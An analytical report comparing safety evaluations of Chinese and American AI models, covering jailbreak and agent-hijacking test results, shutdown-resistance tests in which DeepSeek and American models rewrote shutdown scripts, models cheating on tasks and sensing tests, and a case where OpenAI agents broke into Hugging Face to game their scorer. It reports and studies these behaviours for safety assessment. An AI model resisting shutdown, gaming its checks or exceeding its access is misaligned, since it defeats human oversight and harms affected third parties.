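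A company's silence about testing is weaker evidence that it hasn't tested if companies that test rarely publish the results. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we start with a 50% chance that a company has tested a model for dangerous capabilities, and that no company publishes a test it hasn't run. If 90% of companies that test publish the results, the chance that a silent company has tested is about 9%. If only 20% publish, it is about 44%. China may be closer to the second case, because experts think official vigilance about AI threats makes companies there discreet. If so, a Chinese company's silence is weaker evidence that it hasn't tested than an American company's silence.

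Hidden testing would have to be very good to close the gap in the index. Even if all three Chinese companies had secretly done risk assessments worth the C+ that the American leaders received, their average overall score would rise by at most 0.38, to 1.12, still well below the American average.

Outsiders also can't rely on tests they never see. A hospital can't use a secret result to choose a model, and a regulator can't check whether the test was any good. Anthropic, for example, has promised to match careful rivals, but it can't tell whether that promise applies when a competitor tests in secret. If developers cut corners because they think a rival is doing the same, a careful company that hides its work may make the race more dangerous.

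The lack of disclosure is a strong reason to ask Chinese companies to publish more, but it is weaker evidence that they are more dangerous now, since a company can take precautions without publishing them. Showing that they are less safe requires evidence about what happens inside the companies, and there is very little of it. Tu Jinhao, a former DeepSeek researcher, said on a podcast that the drive to catch up with the United States had overshadowed safety work in China and that most computing power was going to training, according to tech360.tv's *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism*. His account is more direct evidence than a missing document, but it comes from one person, and American companies probably also spend most of their computing power on things other than safety.

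## Tests of Chinese models by American evaluators

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can test the model, even if the company keeps its safety work private. CAISI, the US government's testing body, has tested Chinese models repeatedly since 2025 and generally found them easier to misuse than the American models it chose for comparison. It is less clear how much of the difference reflects the developers' care, because a downloaded model comes without the guardrails that protect most American models.

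### DeepSeek in September 2025

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks or questions) with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. Of these four American models, only gpt-oss has open weights. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines instead of using the company's service, according to Ticong (2025), *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

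The best-known result concerns agent hijacking. An agent is a model that uses software tools to do a job, such as sorting email. CAISI explains that an attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in material it will read, such as a message or a web page, to make it do harm. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' login details.

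Hijacking an agent usually harms the agent's own user, so this result matters most to businesses choosing a model. It suggests that DeepSeek had put less work into making its models reliable, but it doesn't measure whether they would help someone build a weapon. CAISI's jailbreak test comes closer to measuring that. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

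CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. That may matter to users, but it has little to do with catastrophic risk. The capability results are more relevant. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software-engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, so DeepSeek's models were less capable of helping an attacker, even though they were more likely to comply.

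### Later evaluations by CAISI

CAISI has published at least four more evaluations of Chinese models since then.

| Chinese model | Published | What CAISI tested | How it ran the model | American models named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 12 December 2025 | Eight capability benchmarks, censorship | Refers to its DeepSeek method | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Nine capability benchmarks, cost | On its own cloud servers | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 |
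| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 17 July 2026 | Nine capability benchmarks, hijacking, refusals | On its own cloud servers | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 to 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 23 July 2026 | 41 exploit tasks, ten attacks on a simulated network | Before the weights were due for release | None |

CAISI's evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro do not cover safeguards. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier, although DeepSeek's own figures suggested it was level with models released two months earlier. So for more than nine months, the September 2025 figures seem to have been the only ones CAISI had published on how well Chinese models resist manipulation.

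CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) filled that gap, with more mixed results. CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on the model and picked the most effective one for each combination of four malicious tasks and three hiding places (emails, calendar entries and documents). None ever worked. CAISI then used an automated system that keeps searching for better attacks on a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than the other open models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. The 12-fold figure from 2025 is therefore a poor description of Chinese models in general.

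Whether GLM-5.2 refused a request depended heavily on how openly malicious it was. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that had no overtly malicious purpose and asked it to develop an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

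Never refusing exploit tasks isn't necessarily a fault in a model. Defenders write exploits too, to find out which flaws are serious, and refusals can get in their way, as Hugging Face found after its break-in. A model that never refuses these tasks is more useful to both attackers and defenders, and a refusal count doesn't measure which of them gains more.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than the other Chinese models. This result is the most relevant to fears of catastrophe. However, CAISI scored compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a long answer full of mistakes would count against a model just as a dangerous one would.

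CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Britain's government testing body. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to attack. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the test shows that the model can attack small, poorly protected systems, but not whether it can attack well-defended ones.

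In the exploit tests, the most capable American models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. Kimi K3 again had weaker safeguards and less ability than its American rivals, though its ability was growing.

### The tests of early 2025 and newer models

An older test that still comes up in arguments about Chinese AI did more than any other to give DeepSeek a reputation for being unsafe. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried an automated jailbreak on DeepSeek R1 with 50 harmful prompts, and the model blocked none of them. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B failed on 96% of the prompts in the same test, so an open model was not necessarily safer because it was American. OpenAI's closed o1-preview failed on about a quarter.

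In February 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said on a podcast that DeepSeek had done worse than almost any other model in one of his company's tests. The test checked whether models would give out information about biological weapons that is hard to find elsewhere. He added that he didn't think DeepSeek's models were dangerous in this way yet. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and did not publish the questions or say which DeepSeek model it had tested.

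DeepSeek has replaced R1 since then, and its newer models reliably refuse direct harmful requests. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, reports in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. But when attackers with little skill manipulated the model, they succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time. A public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged. The Cisco test also used manipulation, so the two results are comparable, and the attackers' success rate has hardly changed in more than a year.

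Moonshot's newest model has the same weakness. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, also for FAR.AI, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but up to 99.4% under manipulation. How safe these models appear therefore depends heavily on whether a test uses an effective jailbreak.

These results measure whether a model tries to help, not how good its help is. Moonshot says it removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If that worked, an attacker who got past the refusals would find a less capable assistant, but a refusal test wouldn't detect the difference.

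Z.ai's models, by contrast, are getting better at attacks. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, violate its instructions. Z.ai's safeguards must now prevent misuse of a model that is more capable of attacks than GLM-5.2, the one CAISI tested.

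### Comparing a download with a service

When CAISI measured capability in its GLM-5.2 evaluation, it used versions of the strongest American models with their guardrails switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. When it measured refusals and hijacking, it used the public versions of American models, with guardrails on. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 with no added guardrails, as someone who downloaded them would get them. CAISI did not test the Chinese companies' own services and warns that their results might differ.

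This is a sensible way to find out what a criminal can get today. If anything, it understates how easily people can misuse the open models, because CAISI did not test versions altered to remove their trained refusals.

But it's a poor way to find out which company trained its model more carefully, because guardrails alone could, in principle, have produced the whole gap between equally careless models. Suppose that, without guardrails, American models would have answered 94% of the manipulated requests in September 2025, as R1-0528 did. Guardrails that stopped 91% of those answers would have lowered the rate to 8%.

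The inclusion of gpt-oss makes this unlikely. It is downloadable too, so OpenAI can't rely on guardrails to protect it. If CAISI weighted the four American models equally in its average, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, even if the others answered none. It was also about as capable as R1-0528. In the table CAISI published in December, gpt-oss scored higher on both cyber benchmarks (42% to 36% and 50% to 36%) but lower on graduate-level science questions (71% to 81%). OpenAI's training therefore probably did more than DeepSeek's to prevent misuse.

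The GLM-5.2 evaluation has no similar check, because all the American models in its refusal tests are closed. One of them, Opus 4.6, closely matched GLM-5.2 in cyber ability but was tested with its guardrails on. CAISI could separate the effects of training and guardrails by testing the same American models with and without guardrails, or by adding an open American model of similar ability.

Testing a Chinese model with and without its developer's filter would also help. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service, with its filter active, and by running the model's weights on another company's servers without a filter. But the model's step-by-step reasoning was on in the filtered version and off in the unfiltered one, so a difference between the two could come from the filter or from the reasoning.

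How far a Chinese model seems to lag can also depend on which American models it is compared with. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on the exploit benchmark, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured two models that anyone could already pay to use, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at 38.1% and 40.7% on the same benchmark. The set-ups may have differed, since GLM-5.2's score rose from about 21% to 24% between the two reports. Even so, Kimi K3 looks far behind the strongest American models but only slightly behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

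### American models that failed

Every American model that CAISI named in its published results for these evaluations came from OpenAI or Anthropic. These two companies have the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, so the comparison may not hold for Google, Meta or xAI.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tried several hundred thousand prompts on four American models under the same conditions. It then estimated how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

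| Model | Developer | Estimated cost to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for every area tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

In FAR.AI's test, breaking Claude Fable 5 cost at least 240 times as much as breaking Grok 4.5. FAR.AI points out that the figures measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak with its own tools, not a market price, and that a skilled attacker would do better. The test left out Chinese models, so it doesn't show whether Grok is easier to break than DeepSeek. But if breaking Grok costs less than a restaurant dinner, criminals don't need a Chinese model to get help from AI.

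Gemini's result in particular suggests that a developer's safety documents are not enough to judge its models by. Google DeepMind has one of the most detailed safety frameworks, and its index grade was third of nine, but it still released a model whose safeguards could be broken for a few hundred dollars.

xAI and Google can still fix these models, though, because they host them. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence.

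### CAISI's interests and methods

CAISI has a political assignment. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models and to assess the state of international AI competition. When CAISI released its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department also runs the export controls, said the report showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". An agency told to look for faults in Chinese models will find more in them than in American models, even if every test is honest.

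Congress has an interest too. In a joint report released by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November, the committee chairmen warn that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Any model could have hidden faults. But no test could ever clear a Chinese model if bad results count against it and good results are taken to show only that the test missed something.

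CAISI's work is better than the politics around it would suggest. It chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look bad. For GLM-5.2, it published its settings and computing budgets, and it reproduced some of Z.ai's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the model's mathematics scores by 5% to 10%.

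It has also published results that are inconvenient for its department. In September 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but by May 2026 it had found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Its finding that public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2 doesn't support the argument against Chinese AI either.

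Outsiders can't repeat all of this work because CAISI keeps its hijacking test and its cyber and biology questions private. This stops developers from training on the answers and keeps dangerous material out of circulation. CAISI had less reason to withhold the names of the American models in the Kimi K3 evaluation. Without those names, outsiders can't check whether the comparison was reasonable.

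Other groups have confirmed the main points. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, which implies a gap within that range, about four months. The evidence that DeepSeek's refusals are weak under manipulation is even stronger, because Cisco, CAISI and FAR.AI each found this with different questions and in different versions of the model.

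The evidence on GLM-5.2 is less settled. CAISI found it moderately resistant to public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes another evaluation, which found the model only a few months behind on capability but far behind on safety. Both findings could be right if the model resists public jailbreaks but not attacks designed specifically for it.

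No other group appears to have reproduced the finding that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as easy to hijack. An outsider would have to build a similar test from scratch, and the result would apply to a model that DeepSeek released in May 2025.

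## Tests run by Chinese evaluators and developers

CAISI, which belongs to a department that restricts chip sales to China, compared Chinese models mainly with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese evaluators have different interests, and some test a wider range of American developers. They also find that Claude and GPT models have the strongest safeguards. But the other models' safeguards don't divide clearly by country, and neither country's models do well on tests for loss of control.

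### Green, yellow and red zones

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models using the framework it had written with Concordia AI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, AI research that escapes human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Its green zone is below the framework's yellow line, its yellow zone is between the yellow and red lines, and its red zone is beyond the red line.

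No model reached a red zone. Every model was green for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research. Most were green for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were yellow. Most models were yellow for persuasion because they were good at changing people's minds. The laboratory couldn't rule out that most were yellow for biology and chemistry.

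The laboratory's main findings compare types of danger, and reasoning models with other models, but not countries. The three zones would also be a crude way to rank developers, since two models can both be yellow when one is much closer to the red line. The results are too old to show how dangerous current models are. All the July 2025 models were green for cyberattacks, but by August 2026 OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks.

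The laboratory published an updated edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), in February. It has harder cyberattack scenarios, tests whether models can persuade other models, and examines agents that go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. But it covers only five of the original seven dangers, leaving out collusion and, more importantly, biological and chemical weapons. CAISI later found GLM-5.2 much more willing than American models to answer sensitive biology questions, so an up-to-date Chinese comparison on biology would have been especially useful.

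### How Concordia's risk index works

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform provides more evidence about individual developers by tracking models from 15 companies in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In each area, a model gets a capability score and a safety score, which measures how safely it behaves, including how well it refuses harmful requests. The platform combines these scores into a risk index, which is highest for capable models with poor safeguards.

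In a simplified version with invented scores, suppose the index is capability multiplied by the share of safety that is missing. A model with a capability of 80 and a safety score of 90 out of 100 gets 80 × 0.1 = 8. A weaker model with scores of 50 and 60 gets 50 × 0.4 = 20. If its developer raises capability to 75 and safety to 70, the index rises to 75 × 0.3 = 22.5, even though the safeguards have improved.

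A rising index therefore doesn't prove that a developer has become careless, and a low one may just mean that its model is weak. To judge how careful a developer is, we have to look at the safety scores separately.

Concordia's first report covered the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the highest risk index in each area had risen over the past year, by 17% in chemistry, 31% in cyberattacks, 38% in biology and 50% in loss of control. Reasoning models accounted for much of the risk because they were far more capable than other models but only about as safe.

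GPT and Claude models stayed at low risk in every area. For DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, risk in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry rose early on and then fell. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok, as did biology risk for Tencent's Hunyuan.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the strongest models in Concordia's biology tests, so weakness can't explain the low risk of the GPT and Claude families. These were also the only two families that consistently scored above 80 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to 31 kinds of jailbreak. These results strongly support CAISI's view of OpenAI and Anthropic, because Concordia is based in Beijing and has no obvious reason to favour them. But the results don't support the same view of American developers in general, because neither Gemini nor Grok matched that record.

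Concordia's report also shows that a company can look careful or careless depending on which questions an evaluator chooses. In one test of harmful biology questions, 40% of the models refused more than 80% of the time, but in another, only 15% did.

Concordia's more recent findings on loss of control are less encouraging. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the main finding of its report for the first quarter of 2026 was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, after launching version 2.0 of the platform, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase may come from changes in the new version, so comparing it directly with the 17% to 50% increases of 2025 could mislead.

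If safeguards against misuse are improving but safety against loss of control isn't, the case for slowing the less careful side may differ between the two dangers. Developers can copy a rival's refusal training and filters fairly quickly. It's less clear that any developer has a method others could copy for keeping a very capable agent under control.

### DeepSeek models that disable their off switch

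DeepSeek paid Concordia to test V4 Pro 0813, the August 2026 release of its flagship model. Concordia published the results in late November. It tested the model with and without added guardrails, and compared it with Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and the April version of DeepSeek's model.

*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which the model works on a computer containing a script that will switch the model off when it finishes a task. In one run, V4 Pro changed the script so that it only printed a message about suppressing the shutdown, then carried on working. Concordia found that the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

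Another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017, in October. The group's core members come from Tsinghua University in Beijing. DeepSeek gave it no money, computing power or special access, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

| Tester | DeepSeek model | Condition | How often it disabled the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
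| Concordia AI | V4 Pro 0813 | No added guardrails | 40% |
| Concordia AI | V4 Pro 0813 | Guardrails on | 12% |
| Fangcun AI | V4.1 Flash-1017 | Warned that shutdown was imminent | 39% |
| Fangcun AI | V4.1 Flash-1017 | Told explicitly to allow shutdown | 2% |

The match between 40% and 39% is probably a coincidence, since the models and tests differed. But similar results from two groups make it less likely that the behaviour comes from a quirk of one group's test.

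In Fangcun's tests, telling the model to allow the shutdown removed about 95% of the problem, which suggests that it isn't determined to stay on no matter what. Fangcun's researchers think that when the model is only warned of a shutdown, it can put finishing the job ahead of caution. But instructions didn't always work. In a separate long task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite being told not to interfere.

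Both groups noticed that the models often seemed to know they were being tested. Faisal reports that 80% of the runs without guardrails in Concordia's shutdown test contained signs of this. If the 80% and the 40% refer to the same set of runs, at least half of the runs in which V4 Pro disabled the script contained such signs. The model might behave better in real use if it treated the script as part of a puzzle, but it would behave worse if suspecting a test improved its behavior in some runs.

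Concordia found that V4 Pro had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods, so it is unlikely to escape just because it disables a script. Disabling a script would be much more worrying in a model that could also hide what it had done and move to another computer. The case for slowing a developer is largely about what its later models could do.

### The same kind of test on American models

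American models have disabled shutdown scripts too. Palisade Research, a Californian non-profit, published the best-known version of this test in 2025. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple tasks and warned them that a shutdown would interrupt the work. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when explicitly told not to interfere. In some cases, models disabled it up to 97% of the time.

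Palisade's 97% and Concordia's 40% aren't directly comparable, so they don't mean that American models are more than twice as bad as DeepSeek's. The 97% is the highest rate among the many versions of the instructions Palisade tried, while the 40% is a rate across relevant cases. The models Palisade tested were also about a year older than DeepSeek's. OpenAI, Google and xAI have all released new models since, and may have trained the behaviour out of them.

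The wording of the instructions had a large effect in Palisade's tests, as in Fangcun's. Models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown if it came in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. That is odd, because developers expect models to give those instructions more weight. Two evaluators who word or place their instructions differently could get very different rates from the same model without either making a mistake.

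A fair comparison would give current American and Chinese models the same shutdown test, with the same wording, tools and guardrails. Concordia included GPT 5.6 Sol in its comparison group, but its summary gives a shutdown rate only for DeepSeek's model. Without that comparison, the shutdown results are good evidence that DeepSeek has a problem but poor evidence that the problem is worse than at its American rivals.

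Cheating at tasks is another warning sign for loss of control, since an agent that cheats is doing something its user didn't want. Concordia found that V4 Pro sometimes tended to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from the American company Gray Swan, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in an average of 8% of runs across 25 ordinary tasks. Concordia's summary gives no comparable rate for DeepSeek, so these results don't show which model cheats more, but they do show that cheating isn't limited to Chinese models.

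### Jailbreaks and guardrails

Concordia agrees with the American evaluators on jailbreaks. When attackers adapted their methods to V4 Pro, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. FAR.AI had found much the same weakness in the April version, and its *Security Stress Test* notes that one attack can be reused on many questions without changes. DeepSeek paid for Concordia's test, so bias against the company is unlikely to explain the result.

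Concordia also tested how much guardrails help a Chinese model, which CAISI did not. The guardrails improved V4 Pro's resistance to attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the type of danger, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models in Concordia's tests.

Guardrails probably account for some of the gap CAISI measured between downloaded Chinese models and hosted American ones, although DeepSeek's guardrails protect only its own service.

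American models can be jailbroken too. In Gray Swan's tests on chemical weapons, a single jailbreak attempt had a 5.7% chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 12 attempts on Gemini or 50 on GPT. A company that hosts its model can notice repeated attempts and close the account, a further protection that downloaded models lack. Concordia reports falls in a safety score instead of success rates, so its figures for DeepSeek can't be compared directly with these.

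### Tests by DeepSeek and a ministry institute

DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of R1 in September 2025, with a paper in *Nature*. The evaluation used public and in-house tests, and covered several languages as well as jailbreaks. The company concluded that R1's built-in safety was moderate, about the same as that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that adding the company's risk-control system made the model much safer. DeepSeek also admitted that a jailbreak could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that users could undo its safety training by training it further.

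CAISI published much harsher results the same month, but the two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. DeepSeek based its "moderate" rating on a comparison with an American model more than a year old, while CAISI used GPT-5 and Opus 4. DeepSeek's favourable conclusion also depended on a filter that CAISI didn't use. CAISI's 94% figure came from testing R1-0528, a later version, with a common jailbreak, and DeepSeek had conceded that its model was vulnerable to jailbreaks.

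The *Nature* paper shows that DeepSeek was testing for at least some dangers before it had a published safety policy. Its evidence is limited because DeepSeek itself chose the tests, the comparison models and the label "moderate". American developers' safety reports are limited in the same way.

Chinese companies have since started to use outside testers. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent worked with two safety firms, Fangcun AI and Alice, to test its Hy4 model before release. That timing is better than DeepSeek's. Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro 0813 appeared more than three months after DeepSeek released the model, too late for its findings to affect anyone who had already downloaded it.

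Outside testers can still have ties to the companies they test. DeepSeek paid Concordia, and Concordia also wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Z.ai, which makes one of the models Concordia used for comparison. Brian Tse of Concordia is an author of both the framework and the DeepSeek assessment. The unflattering shutdown result suggests that these ties didn't stop Concordia from reporting bad news, but they are still a reason to prefer results that a group without such ties, such as Fangcun, has confirmed.

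The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, tests models with help from a national AI industry alliance. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a later CAICT report that found high safety and security risks in Chinese models but kept most of the results anonymous.

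Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, and the authorities may learn which company did badly even if the public doesn't. But outsiders can't use the results to compare DeepSeek with Alibaba, let alone with OpenAI. The results are still evidence against the idea that China ignores these problems, since a government institute found serious faults in domestic models and published them. Because it left out the names, the companies have little public reason to improve.

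### Where Chinese and American testers disagree

Concordia and CAISI disagree most clearly about open weights. Concordia's *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* rates open-weight models roughly level with closed ones on safety overall, and notably lower only in biology. CAISI found open-weight models clearly weaker on several measures. Concordia compared broad groups of models, and its closed group included products much weaker than Claude and GPT. CAISI compared Chinese models with some of the best-protected closed models available. Both findings can be right, but Concordia's is less informative about the companies most likely to reach the frontier first.

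CAISI tests Chinese models without guardrails, while Concordia reports results with and without them. Concordia's approach is more useful for comparing the risks from Chinese and American developers, because it separates the effect of a developer's training from that of its filters.

Concordia found V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities below those of the leading closed and open-weight models in all five areas it tested. CAISI had estimated that the April version was about eight months behind the American frontier. The Chinese evaluator and the American one agree that DeepSeek's models are less capable of causing harm but easier to misuse than the best American models.

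### How the ranking changes with the harm

Two broader comparisons from September 2026 show how much the ranking of developers depends on the danger assessed and the method used. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) uses public tests to score nine developers on the four dangers in the European code of practice.

| Developer | Country | Overall score | Cyberattack grade |
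|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 73.5 | B |
| OpenAI | United States | 67.5 | B |
| xAI | United States | 59.6 | B |
| Z.ai | China | 59.3 | B- |
| Google | United States | 50.9 | C |
| Alibaba | China | 48.3 | C |
| Meta | United States | 33.9 | D+ |
| DeepSeek | China | 31.6 | D- |
| Mistral | France | 17.9 | F |

The American companies score higher on average here too, 57.1 to 46.4. But Z.ai is level with xAI and well ahead of Google, and Alibaba is well ahead of Meta. DeepSeek is last among the eight American and Chinese companies, which is one more reason not to judge the other Chinese companies by its results.

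xAI's third place is the strangest result. The Future of Life Institute gave the company an F, and Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. One likely reason is that some of the tests behind the dashboard use direct requests or multiple-choice questions. A model can refuse a plain request for a weapon and still give in to a jailbreak, and it can choose the reassuring answer about wanting power without behaving that way as an agent.

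*FUSE* (2026) uses a different method, in which an attacker asks for increasingly dangerous help over several rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.8 scored highest on defence, at 99.6 out of 100. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 were statistically tied in the mid-90s, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 73.3. DeepSeek's models lost points mostly for providing harmful content, rather than for failing to recognise that the requests were escalating.

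Kimi's result seems to conflict with FAR.AI's finding that a few lines of text got Kimi K3.1 Pro to comply with up to 99.4% of harmful requests. The two tests used different versions of Kimi, but the difference in attacks probably matters more. Moonshot seems to have trained its models to resist gradual escalation but not purpose-built jailbreaks. It looks as careful as OpenAI when tested with the first kind of attack and much less careful when tested with the second, which a determined attacker would choose because it works.

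A single model's safeguards can be stronger against one danger than another. In *FUSE*, Claude Opus 4 scored 97 for biology but 82 for chemistry, although its knowledge of chemistry was greater. A developer may have concentrated on the danger it considered worst, which would be sensible. But averaging the two scores would hide the weaker protection.

Testers in both countries give OpenAI and Anthropic a real lead over the Chinese developers on misuse, while Google and xAI are much less consistently ahead. The evidence on loss of control is weaker and more mixed. Concordia singled out Grok for a sharp rise in risk, Palisade found several American models disabling their shutdown scripts, and two Chinese groups found DeepSeek's models doing the same. People who want to slow China because jailbroken models could help terrorists can cite tests by Chinese evaluators, but there is no comparable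 ranking for those who mainly fear an AI system that people can't switch off.

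## Accidents, misuse and halted work on each side

Tests leave it unclear whether American or Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of a model, and known accidents don't settle the question either. The most serious accident to become public happened at OpenAI, which has the second-highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index. But the public usually learns of an accident only if the company looks for it and admits it, or if a victim, a court or a journalist reveals it. All of this is probably more common in the United States than in China.

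### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for the AI safety organisation METR, and Greenblatt works for another, Redwood Research.

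The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the program that scored them worked. They don't seem to have been seeking money or freedom. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for a way to fool the scoring program. Most already had the right answers, which they had got by cheating, but they wrongly assumed that the program would check their methods. The attack did not improve their scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

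The agents did limited damage. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data and login details. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

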